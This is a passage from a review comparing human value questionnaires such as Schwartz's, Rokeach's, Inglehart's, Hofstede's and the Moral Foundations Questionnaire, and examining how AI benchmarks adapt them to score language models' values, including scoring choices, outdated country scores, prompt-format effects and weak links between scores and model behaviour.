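The predictions favoured Schwartz. The figures below are percentages of variance explained, adjusted for the number of values in each set.

| Outcome | Schwartz's values | Gouveia's values | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 14 | 6 | 15 |
| Mental health | 16 | 3 | 17 |
| Environmental habits | 23 | 8 | 24 |

Gouveia's values added at most one percentage point to Schwartz's, while Schwartz's added between 9 and 16 to Gouveia's. This may not mean that Schwartz's instrument is better, because the comparison was uneven. His questionnaire has 57 items and Gouveia's has 18, and some of his items resemble the outcomes, as Hanel and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a student who says that caring for nature is important will probably also report turning off the lights. All the outcomes were self-reports, and 212 of the 236 students in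 this analysis were women. A Brazilian comparison by Lima in 2012 had slightly favoured Gouveia.

Hanel and colleagues also describe a 2013 paper in which Datler, Jagodzinski and Schmidt compared Schwartz's ten values with Inglehart's model. Inglehart's measure was less internally consistent, but it predicted openness to immigration, church attendance and life satisfaction more consistently. Church attendance and life satisfaction are not fair tests if the measure includes the indicators on Inglehart's map, because those indicators cover how important God is to people and how happy they are.

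### From Rokeach's words to Schwartz's portraits

Schwartz built his first survey largely from Rokeach's values, so the newer theory ought to cover the older list. De Wet and colleagues tested this with 453 social science students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa, who answered Schwartz's 21 portraits and rated 35 of Rokeach's 36 values. The researchers ran exploratory factor analyses in two rounds. The first reduced the portraits to six factors and Rokeach's values to nine. The second sorted these fifteen factors into five broader groups.

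One of the five groups included nothing from Schwartz's portraits. Its core was six of Rokeach's values: self-respect, wisdom, broadminded, independent, imaginative and courageous. Another group, centred on openness to change and on freedom and equality, came entirely from the portraits. The researchers therefore concluded that neither questionnaire fully covers the other, though they noted that Schwartz's longer questionnaires have items close to all six values missing from the portraits.

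The wording of the items casts doubt on both gaps. The portraits include a person who values "thinking up new ideas", one who likes to be free and not depend on others, and one who listens to people who are different. These descriptions closely match "imaginative", "independent" and "broadminded". Rokeach's lists also include freedom, equality and an exciting life, which suggests that openness, freedom and equality are not missing from them. The analysis may have separated rating a word from comparing oneself with a portrait, rather than one set of values from another.

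Pooling the three countries could also have created factors if students in one country gave higher ratings than students in another. A simpler test would have been to correlate matching items, such as "independent" and the portrait of an independent person.

In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) had far more data. They tried to rebuild Schwartz's ten values from the answers of a Dutch panel that has rated Rokeach's values since 2008. They first assigned items to values by meaning, then checked the items' positions on maps of ten random subsamples drawn from 6,768 people. They rebuilt only eight of the ten values, because no item suited tradition or power. The two items for self-direction had an alpha of only 0.18.

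The circle from Rokeach's items closely matched the one from the Dutch sample of the European Social Survey, with a congruence of 0.97 (anything above 0.95 counts as equal). But Smallenbroek and colleagues had made a close match more likely by discarding items that fitted badly, starting the mapping from the positions that Schwartz's theory predicts, and making the program place the values on a circle.

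The scores themselves agreed less well. Self-direction ranked second in importance in the European Social Survey but fifth with Rokeach's items, which no longer included "independent" and "freedom". Older people scored higher on conformity with Schwartz's portraits, but not with Rokeach's words. The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show how closely one person's scores on the two instruments would match.

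### The same countries on different maps

The instruments agree strongly on one dimension when researchers use them to compare countries. Schwartz's separate theory of national cultures contrasts embeddedness, in which people belong to a collective and share its way of life, with autonomy, in which they pursue their own ideas and pleasures. Hanel and colleagues report that earlier research found Inglehart's materialism and postmaterialism to correlate highly with this dimension and with Hofstede's individualism. Akaliyski and colleagues also found a fairly high correlation between Hofstede's individualism scores and Schwartz's measure.

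Across 47 countries, Schwartz's dimension correlates at 0.82 with Inglehart's dimension from survival to self-expression, but only after rotating Inglehart's map by 27 degrees. Rotation is legitimate because factor analysis doesn't fix the direction of the axes, though it also raises the correlation. If Inglehart's two dimensions are uncorrelated, the correlation without rotation would be about 0.82 × cos 27°, or 0.73.

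The second dimensions of the two maps are almost uncorrelated, with or without rotation. Inglehart's runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Schwartz's runs from hierarchy and mastery, which accept unequal power and encourage self-assertion, to egalitarianism and harmony.

Even the agreement on the first dimension has more than one explanation. Rich countries tend to score high on individualism, autonomy and self-expression, and their people also have more schooling and live longer. Three measures that each followed economic development for different reasons would still correlate highly. Outside evidence is mixed on whether the three measures are interchangeable. In the studies that Hanel and colleagues review, Schwartz's cultural dimensions were related to international trade, while Hofstede's were not. All three researchers' dimensions were related about equally strongly to how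 peaceful countries are.

### Personal values and moral foundations

Schwartz's surveys and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire have separate origins, so agreement between them is more informative than agreement between Schwartz's surveys and Rokeach's. Gilad Feldman combined five large samples totaling 32,492 people. People who put self-transcendence above self-enhancement tended to score higher on the individualizing foundations of care and fairness. Those who put conservation above openness tended to score higher on the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality*, from Victoria University of Wellington, describes another meta-analysis that linked care and fairness to the contrast between self and others.

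But Feldman also found that each set of scores added to what the other could predict about moral attitudes and behaviour. Gouveia's values had added hardly anything to what Schwartz's could predict. Values and foundations are therefore related but distinct.

One reason the instruments don't agree more closely is that their items differ, even though benevolence, universalism and care are all defined in terms of other people's welfare. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* points out that Schwartz's first survey measures universalism partly with wisdom, a world of beauty and unity with nature, and benevolence with honesty and true friendship. Only the care items are directly about suffering.

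*Basic value orientations and moral foundations* (Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) reduced the problem of rating habits by adding ratings from people who knew the participants. Among 924 people, conservation and the binding foundations partly converged. Self-transcendence and the individualizing foundations sound more alike but did not converge. A comparison of 555 twin pairs did suggest that some of the same genetic influences affect both.

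*Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that the moral foundations form a single group in Morocco. Feldman's two-part match may also be harder to find where this happens.

*Morality and politics* (Miles and Vaisey, 2015) compared more theories at once, using 19 scales in a national sample of 1,508 American adults. Besides values and moral foundations, the scales covered James Davison Hunter's theory of moral authority and George Lakoff's theory that people think of the nation as a family. A factor analysis reduced the 19 scales to three factors.

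| Factor | Scales with high loadings |
|---|---|
| Order | Conformity, tradition, security, authority, purity, belief in divine authority, strict parenting |
| Other-focus | Fairness, care, universalism |
| Self-focus | Power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation |

Order and other-focus best predicted whether people were conservative or liberal, but some individual scales improved the prediction further. The improvement came mainly from the items on equality and nature in the universalism scale, and from the statement that killing a human being can never be right in the care scale. Researchers lose these details when they keep only the broad factors.

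The results for the foundations are less certain than the rest because these respondents had never taken the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Miles and Vaisey estimated their answers from another national survey, using the questions shared by both surveys. Any link between foundations and values that those questions did not capture would be missing from the estimates.

### Starting from words

A lexical study begins with a language instead of a theory. Researchers assume that a language will have words for the important distinctions, so they collect the words people use for what matters to them and see how those words group together. Smallenbroek and colleagues trace Rokeach's list partly to two lexical sources, Allport and Odbert's 1936 study of names for personality traits and a 1968 list of 555 trait words. Rokeach selected only a few of the candidates, so the missing items for power and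 tradition don't show that ordinary language lacks words for them.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues compiled a much larger dictionary, with over 1,000 value terms. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* describes their tests of it on blogs, fiction, Facebook posts and short essays. The four broad domains of Schwartz's circle appeared clearly in all the collections, but the ten values were less stable. Universalism tended to merge with conservation, and hedonism lay close to benevolence, which the theory puts almost opposite it. One possible reason is that people often write about enjoyment and about friends or family in the same passage, so the words can occur together even if the motives differ.

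This is only partly a lexical test, because the compilers chose words by theoretical criteria and from earlier lists of values. *From Affect to Values* describes a Chinese dictionary that began as a translation of the English one and kept Schwartz's framework. Neither dictionary could easily have revealed a kind of value that Schwartz had overlooked. A strictly lexical study would have to derive its categories from the words.

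### A common core and its limits

The argument that this research has accumulated knowledge rests on two recurring contrasts, self against others and openness against order. They organize Schwartz's circle, match the two groups of moral foundations, and appear in the dictionary research. When Hanel and colleagues mapped Schwartz's and Gouveia's values in four dimensions, they could still recognize only the four broad domains at the ends of these contrasts.

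Much of this evidence is not independent, since most of the comparisons used Schwartz's items or categories. The contrasts between values also vary. Miles and Vaisey found that self-focus and other-focus were separate factors rather than opposite ends of one, and that stimulation grouped with power and achievement rather than opposing order. Similarly, in surveys across many countries, openness tends to go with self-enhancement, and conservation with self-transcendence, so the main division is between personal and social concerns. The opposition between growth and self-protection is pronounced only in richer countries.

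Beyond the core, the instruments disagree in several ways. Within Schwartz's theory, the number of values matters least, because researchers can divide the same circle into ten parts or nineteen. The boundaries between values matter more. Schwartz counts freedom as self-direction, but in all ten Dutch subsamples it fell among the universalism items, so a person's self-direction score can depend on where a researcher puts that one word.

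The hardest disagreements to dismiss are about which values to include. Hanel and colleagues note that Schwartz's values do not separate artistic from intellectual interests, which Spranger treated as two of his six main types, and that Gouveia's list does not explicitly include self-direction. Gouveia includes health, which Rokeach left out. Purity has its own scale in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire but not in Schwartz's surveys. Correlating existing scales cannot settle which of these belong in a complete list, because a scale can't measure a value that none of its items mention.

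## AI benchmarks built on these questionnaires

Tests of the values expressed by language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) are usually based on a theory from psychology or survey research. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) reviewed fourteen such tests in *GYROval*. Five give the model a human questionnaire directly, five use new items written around an existing theory, and the other four draw on established test batteries, survey data or collections of items.

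### From questionnaire to test

Turning a questionnaire into a test takes five steps, and each one fixes something that is hard to change later.

Researchers first choose a version of the questionnaire, and that choice determines which values they can score. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) used Schwartz's 40 portraits from 2001, which cover ten values. For *AI and My Values* (2026), the researchers asked Schwartz for the most recent version, the PVQ-RR, which covers nineteen.

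Benchmark developers rewrite the questionnaire items as prompts, and the wording determines whose values the answers describe. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, changed "Do you feel" in Hofstede's questionnaire to "Does the average person feel" to make sure the models would respond. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, told each model that it was "an average human being" and then asked how happy it was. In one prompt, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) instead asks the model for the values "typically associated with your responses and behavior". Answers to the first two prompts are guesses about people in general, so a model could correctly guess that most people want a secure job without giving security any special weight in its own advice.

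The third step is to constrain the answers. Tao and colleagues ended each question with an instruction to give only a number and no reasons, and refined the wording until the models complied, so a model that would otherwise have replied "it depends" had to pick a number. Researchers also decide how many times to ask each question. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) asked a model each question 50 times and kept the most common answer, so an answer that came up 26 times counted as much as one that came up every time. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presented the answer scale in both directions and averaged the results, because the order of the options can affect a model's choice.

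Scoring determines which items count towards each value, and how much. Most researchers copy the published scoring key, but their results may still be on different scales. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire averages six answers from 0 to 5. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) adds up six answers from 1 to 6, so a total of 30 there corresponds to 4.0 on the original scale.

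Finally, researchers compare the scores with human data or with a target profile, a set of scores they want the model to reach. Human data come from a particular population at a particular time. The Norwegian comparison group, for example, is 1,282 people who answered in September 2021. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) turns the answers of 94,728 people in the World Values Survey into more than 20 million test examples. The model receives a person's demographic details and a survey question, and has to predict the answer. The person's recorded answer counts as correct, even if people like them have since changed their minds.

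### Schwartz's ten values in 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tested 23 closed models and 83 open ones, which their developers have released for others to run. Each model answered 300,000 prompts, about 31.8 million in total, and received a score for each of Schwartz's ten original values.

The researchers took questions from the World Values Survey rather than from Schwartz, and decided which of his ten values each answer should raise or lower. A question about teaching children obedience, for example, might add to conformity and subtract from self-direction. This procedure relies on annotators' judgment to link answers to values, whereas Schwartz had evidence from how people's answers correlated. Smallenbroek and colleagues had trouble rebuilding Schwartz's values from Rokeach's items, which is a reason to be cautious about this procedure.

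The theory of nineteen values was fourteen years old by then. Dividing Schwartz's circle into ten values is still legitimate, so the older list mainly loses detail, but some of that detail matters for AI. The refined theory separates independent thought from independent action, which the older list combines into a single self-direction score. A developer might want a model to favour independent thought while being wary of independent action.

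Other recent projects used Schwartz's own questionnaires. Didenko and colleagues list a 2026 study in which Zhang and Han gave 30 models the oldest questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) used the newest to test whether a computer could recover the nineteen values from the wording of the items.

| Version | Values covered | AI research from 2025 and 2026 |
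|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey (1992) | Ten | Zhang and Han |
| PVQ-40 (2001) | Ten | *Teaching Values to Machines*; *Knowing But Not Doing* |
| PVQ-21 (in use since 2002) | Ten | *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, alongside the PVQ-40 |
| PVQ-RR (developed after 2012) | Nineteen | *AI and My Values*; *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* |

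All of these measure "Schwartz values", but their scores are not interchangeable, as the Israeli students' answers to the value words and the portraits showed.

New benchmark items can also depend on an old version of a questionnaire. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* draws on a collection of replies to everyday questions. The replies mention current, realistic situations, but each counts as evidence of a value because people who identified with it also tended to score high on that value in a questionnaire. According to Didenko and colleagues, that questionnaire was the PVQ-21, a short form from 2002.

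The Value Compass leaderboard report found that most models rank Schwartz's values in the order typical of people across cultures. Among some differences, OpenAI's o3-mini scored higher on self-direction and stimulation, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 showed a distinctive preference for conformity.

### Twelve models on the cultural map

In a study first posted in 2023 and later extended to GPT-4o, Tao and colleagues set out a method for placing models on Inglehart's two-dimensional map. They used the map's ten standard indicators and 393,536 human responses from surveys conducted between 2005 and 2022. For each indicator, they subtracted the human average from the model's answer and divided by the human standard deviation. They then combined the ten results into two totals, using weights from an analysis of the human answers, and rescaled the totals to match the published map. GPT-4o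 was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, most of them small. These are some of the positions they found with neutral prompts:

| Model | Survival (low) to self-expression (high) | Traditional (low) to secular-rational (high) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 |
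| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Llama3.1-8B | No position | No position |

All ten models with a position were in the self-expression half of the map, including those from China. This agrees with Tao and colleagues' finding that GPT models resemble English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The exact positions are harder to interpret, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come from the same company but are about 3.05 units apart, three quarters of the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan.

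Different scoring may be part of the reason. Tao and colleagues standardized answers using the spread among individual people, while Nguyen and Ahmad used the spread among country averages, which is much smaller. If individual answers about happiness have a standard deviation of 0.75 and country averages have one of 0.25, an answer one point from the mean is 1.3 standard deviations away by the first method and 4 by the second. The second method can therefore place a model far outside the range of real countries, even though both studies used the same ten questions and rescaling formula.

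Placing a model on the map requires ten numbers, so a model that refuses a question has no position. Llama3.1-8B is missing because it declined to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion. AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, is missing because it declined the one on national pride. These refusals may reflect how the developers trained the models.

A revised index, Welzel's measure of emancipative values, had existed since 2013. The three indicators he dropped from the map's ten (happiness, trust and signing petitions) are especially unsuitable for language models. A model has never signed a petition, so its answer can only be made up or an estimate of what the average person has done. The original ten are still in regular use. For example, *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists all ten.

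Didenko and colleagues kept two broad dimensions from this tradition, sacred versus secular values and emancipative values, but replaced the survey questions. Their benchmark has 225 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. They gave it to twenty models and reported how often each model chose the option at one end of a dimension. They left the models off the country map because percentages of choices and countries' factor scores are in different units, so comparing them would be misleading. As a result, the results don't show whether a model is closer to Finland or to Jordan.

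### Hofstede's old and new American scores

Luther and Brown used the 2013 version of Hofstede's module, which is still the latest. They tested four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek in English and Chinese, sometimes telling a model to answer as an average American or an average Chinese person. Each model completed 20 surveys under each of six conditions, for a total of 17,280 answers.

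To measure how closely a model matched the United States, they added up its distances from the American scores on Hofstede's six dimensions. They called a total of 90 or less, an average of 15 per dimension, a strong alignment. For GPT-5 in English with no nationality given, the sum was

17.5 + 6 + 3.75 + 19.75 + 19.25 + 10.5 = 76.75

The 6 is the difference between GPT-5's individualism score of 85 and the United States' score of 91. But The Culture Factor had replaced the American 91 with 60 in October 2023, two years before Luther and Brown's paper. The last column below changes only that score, from 91 to 60.

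| Model, in English | Individualism | Total distance with 91 | Total distance with 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 68.5 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 104.25 | 76.25 | 107.25 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 76.75 | 95.75 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 86.5 | 56.5 |

GPT-4o moves from fourth place to first, and the other three no longer count as strongly aligned. (GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 remain further away with either score.) The models' answers are the same in both columns.

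Luther and Brown did not necessarily use the wrong score, since Hofstede's own website still lists 91. Updating the long-term orientation score as well could change the totals again. But the finding that DeepSeek-V3 is the closest to American culture depends on which of two published scores is used, and a reader who sees only the finding would not know this.

Hofstede also did not publish the constants in his formulas, so Luther and Brown chose ones that centred their results on 50. Their lowest individualism score was −6, from GPT-5 when they told it in English to answer as a Chinese person. The next lowest was 9.75. If they had left out that one condition, centring the results on 50 would have made every other individualism score about 7.9 points lower. A model's distance from the United States therefore depends partly on which other models and prompts the researchers included.

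Other studies handled the constants differently. *CulturePark* (2024) chose constants that anchor the models' answers to Hofstede's older data, which can remove some of the distance between a model and a country before anyone measures it. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), an early study of GPT-3.5 and other models, compared rankings, which don't change when every score on a dimension goes up or down by the same amount. Comparing rankings is safer, but it can't show how far a model is from a country.

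### Old and new moral foundations

*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* tested several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a version of Google's PaLM with the 30-item questionnaire and the 2011 scoring key. The paper's first version appeared in 2023, the same year as the questionnaire's second version, so its use of the older questionnaire is understandable.

Later researchers could choose between the two versions. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) used the second, citing the criticism of the original fairness scale. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models the second version's 36 items and questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. It concluded that American values persist in the Chinese models. This finding fits the DeepSeek results and is somewhat stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on Hofstede's scores.

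In September 2026 the Norwegian project was still using the older version, with fairness as a single scale, to steer models' answers towards particular foundations. The older version had a validated Norwegian translation and a large set of Norwegian answers to compare with, which made it more useful in some ways than a newer questionnaire without them. In those answers, care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and people scored 5 to 7 points lower on loyalty, authority and purity than on the other two. But these figures cannot show whether Norwegians who scored high on fairness wanted equal incomes or rewards for effort.

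### An invented example: one fairness score or two

The two models below are invented, but the items come from the second version of the questionnaire, as reproduced in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Answers run from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). Model A's answers strongly favour reward by merit and reject equal outcomes, while Model B's answers moderately support both.

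| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| People who are more hardworking should end up with more money | 5 | 3 |
| People should be rewarded in proportion to what they contribute | 5 | 4 |
| The world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money | 1 | 3 |
| Society would have fewer problems if people had the same income | 1 | 4 |
| **One scale:** fairness | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| **Two scales:** proportionality | 5.0 | 3.5 |
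| **Two scales:** equality | 1.0 | 3.5 |

If equality and proportionality share one scale, Model A gets a middling 3.0, the same as a model that answered 3 to everything. On separate scales, it gets the highest possible score for proportionality and the lowest for equality.

The ranking also changes, with Model B first on the single fairness scale. If a company wants a model that supports rewarding effort and uses "fairness" as the closest available measure, it will pick Model B, even though Model A scores 1.5 points higher on proportionality.

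Even the single-scale ranking depends on the mix of items. If a share *p* of the items concerns merit and the rest equality, and the models keep answering in the same way, Model A's score is

5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*

and Model B's stays at 3.5. Model A therefore comes first as soon as more than five eighths of the items are about merit. A benchmark's author could reverse the ranking by replacing one of the two equality items with a third about merit, which would give Model A 4.0.

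A single average can't distinguish strong, opposite answers from lukewarm ones, although the example is exaggerated. The real fairness scale of 2011 was not a simple mixture of these two kinds of item, and some of its statements could appeal to people with either view. Real models may also give less extreme answers.

### Describing a model and setting a target

Researchers have mostly used these benchmarks to describe what models express, but they also use the scores as targets when deciding how a model should change. *Value FULCRA* (2023) proposed aligning models with Schwartz's ten values, and labelled each reply −1, 0 or 1 on each value. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used the World Values Survey both to measure models and to guide fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. *CulFiT* (2025) trained models on material about different cultures, then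 judged them by how close they came to Hofstede's scores for nine of those cultures.

An outdated category does less harm in a description, because researchers can correct it later. If they kept the models' answers, they can sort them into new scales without questioning the models again. The table for Model A is an example. Correcting Luther and Brown's results only required replacing one American score and adding up the distances again.

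Training a model to reach a target score changes the model itself. Suppose a developer wants Model A to be fairer and trains it to score 4.0 on the single scale. Its answers about merit are already at the maximum, so its score can rise from 3.0 to 4.0 only if its two answers about equal incomes rise from 1 to 3. The training would therefore make the model less opposed to equal incomes, though the developer had asked only for more fairness. With two scales, the developer would have had to decide openly whether they wanted that change.

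A revised country score can also change how a developer should adjust a model. If a developer wanted GPT-4o to match the United States on individualism, they would have to raise the model's score of 60.5 by about 30 points to reach the older US score of 91. With the newer US score of 60, the model would need no adjustment, and a developer who had already trained it towards 91 would have to train it back.

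The same goes for categories that a newer theory has divided, such as self-direction. A reply that encourages independent thinking and one that encourages acting without permission could both earn a 1 for self-direction in *Value FULCRA*. Training that rewards a high self-direction score could therefore encourage both kinds of reply, even if the developer wanted only the first.

How much harm an outdated target does depends on what the revision changed. In people, loyalty scores from the old and new versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are closely related, but old fairness scores are only weakly related to new proportionality scores. If the same is true in models, a target based on the old loyalty scale would probably do much less harm than one based on the old fairness scale.

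Some targets are also easy to withdraw. Tao and colleagues asked models to answer like a person born and living in a given country, which requires no training. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance between its answers and the countries on the map from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved the match for 71% of them. For Finland, however, it increased the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. A user who notices this can delete the instruction, whereas a developer who had trained a model for Finnish users in the same direction would find the change harder to undo.

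Survey targets have another drawback. If 60% of a country's people answer 8 to a question and 40% answer 2, the average is 5.6. A model trained to give that average would match the country's score but misrepresent nearly everyone in it. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) examines this kind of trade-off between matching a culture and preserving its diversity. It relies on a survey wave conducted from 2017 to 2021 and acknowledges that the timeliness of such data is a concern throughout the field.

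A developer who reruns the benchmark may not notice any of this. After training, Model A would score 4.0 for fairness, as intended, but that single score would not show that its answers on equal incomes had changed while its answers on merit had stayed the same.

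## Whether the questionnaires measure values in language models

A developer who trains a model towards a questionnaire score assumes that the score reflects more than the model's answers to the questions. Psychologists have some evidence that this is true for people, but that evidence does not automatically apply to language models.

### Why validity does not carry over

Psychologists choose a questionnaire's items and check its scores in a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a language model does not belong to that population. The loadings and intercepts estimated from people may therefore not describe how a model produces its answers.

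Language models may also lack the values that the questionnaires measure in people. Schwartz traced conformity, for example, to people's need to cooperate and hold their groups together. A model has no group to hold together, so his theory gives no reason to expect conformity in it, though it could have learned something similar from human writing.

Researchers would test a new human population for measurement invariance, but that requires a sample, and nobody has settled what a sample of language models would be. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few underlying ones, so they were not independent respondents. Some researchers treat different models as different people. Others use repeated runs of one model. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), for example, had each model sort 140 statements many times. Still others ask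 one model to play many characters. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) treated each model as one individual and left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis because both require a sample.

Average scores that resemble people's are weak evidence that a test works on a model. Suppose a model answers 4 to every item of a five-point personality test, and half the items are reverse-scored. It gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other, for an average of 3. Human averages on one such test range from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that gives the same answer regardless of the question would score like a typical person.

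None of this proves that the questionnaires fail with models. It means that researchers have to validate them again, and several groups have tried.

### Wording, order and format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, and compared asking for an option's number with asking for its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. The changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so format alone could change which country a model seems to resemble.

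Jung and colleagues tested 17 models, from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire and on scales of sexism and racism. Rewording the items had little effect on most models, which were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both wordings. Reversing the answer options made the models much less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism scale, about what random answering would give on a five- or six-point scale. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research that found reversal has little effect on people.

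Averaging the scores from the two orders, as some researchers do, only partly solves the problem. A model that always picks the first of six options scores 1 in one order and 6 in the other, so its average of 3.5 looks like a moderate opinion.

Leaving out a neutral option can also create an apparent preference. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. Its answers on a four-point scale without a midpoint produced a ranking of countries, but when the scale had a midpoint, the model chose "no preference" every time. Training may have taught the model to give the neutral answer whenever it is available, so that answer isn't necessarily more revealing. Still, the ranking alone is poor evidence of a settled bias. Khan and colleagues caution that their results don't invalidate all such evaluations.

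There is less evidence on the effect of language. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that using a country's language usually brought models' scores closer to that country's. However, the models' scores for all the countries clustered near the middle of most dimensions, so there was little variation for language to explain.

*Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models and found that the larger ones in a family distinguished better between Schwartz's values, while smaller ones scored them all about the same. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports that answers became more concentrated from GPT-2 to GPT-5. It also found that descriptions of social pressure easily shifted scores for power, stimulation and hedonism but barely affected those for universalism and benevolence.

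The same paper's figures do not show a general improvement, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among the newest models it covers, had the most widely spread answers, at 0.480 and 0.453, compared with 0.099 for the much older GPT-3.5. A low spread is not always good, because a model can be perfectly consistent by giving the same answer regardless of the question.

### Do models reproduce the value circle?

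In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues gave six models Schwartz's PVQ-RR 300 times under each of several prompts. They mapped the correlations between the nineteen values and measured how far each map was from the human one. Lower figures in the table mean a closer match, and all are for the setting that allowed more random variation in the answers.

| Model | Plain instructions | A name | Age, gender, job and hobby | One important value |
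|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

With plain instructions, the answers did not form the circle found in human data. This is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it seems, because the circle describes differences between people, and one person who took the questionnaire 300 times in a day might not produce it either.

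The last column comes from prompts such as "answer as a person that is" followed by a phrase like "obeying all rules and laws". The models then scored that value highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and the opposite values lowest. For most models, the scores roughly followed a cosine wave around the circle. If they followed it exactly and the researchers named each value in turn, two values separated by an angle *d* would correlate at

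*r* = cos *d*

With nineteen evenly spaced values, neighbours are about 19 degrees apart and would correlate at 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart at 0, and opposite values at −1. The circle therefore appears because the models can infer what else a person with a given priority would care about. This ability reflects accurate information about human values and is useful for simulating survey respondents, but it doesn't show which values guide the model when nobody assigns it a character.

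The results for names are more impressive, because a name doesn't directly describe a person's values. Gemma 2 9B came close to the human map with names alone, but Gemini Pro and the Llama models did not. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, well-being and other subjects. A single component explained 47.1% of the differences between models' questionnaire scores. It was related to how readily a model endorsed statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and to how socially desirable the statements were. Two models can therefore differ on many scales mainly because one more readily answers as if it had an inner life.

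The 47.1% figure is probably somewhat high because Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to one main pattern in the models' own answers instead of using its published scales, which makes a common pattern easier to find. Scores on the component also varied among models from the same company, with GPT-5.4 at 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro at −10.34, so the component doesn't simply reflect a style shared by a company's models.

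Some evidence suggests a more familiar structure. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five factors from text that models had written. Risk-taking correlated at 0.60 with Schwartz's self-direction and 0.58 with stimulation, but at −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity. This resembles the opposition between openness and conservation in human values. Another factor, rationality, did not correlate strongly with any of Schwartz's values.

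Different methods also give different results for which values models put first. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models typically score high on universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, and low on power and achievement. *Do LLMs Have Values?* most often finds stimulation ranked first, which is opposite conformity and security on Schwartz's circle. The two papers cover different models, which could explain some of the difference, but the second paper's scoring is also suspect. It ranks power second in its global human average, whereas Rozen and colleagues note that people across societies give dominance low importance. Its power scores may therefore measure something other than Schwartz's value.

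### Do the answers predict behaviour?

Jung and colleagues compared test scores with what models did in ordinary tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Scores on related tests correlated much as they do in people (0.47 for sexism and racism, for example), but the links between test scores and behaviour were weak or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, yet filled letters for women with words such as "warm" and "generous".

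Each test had only one matching task, and the tasks were imperfect. Someone could reject every hostile statement about women and still describe women in stereotyped terms. The negative correlations are still a serious problem for anyone who uses the scores to choose the least biased model.

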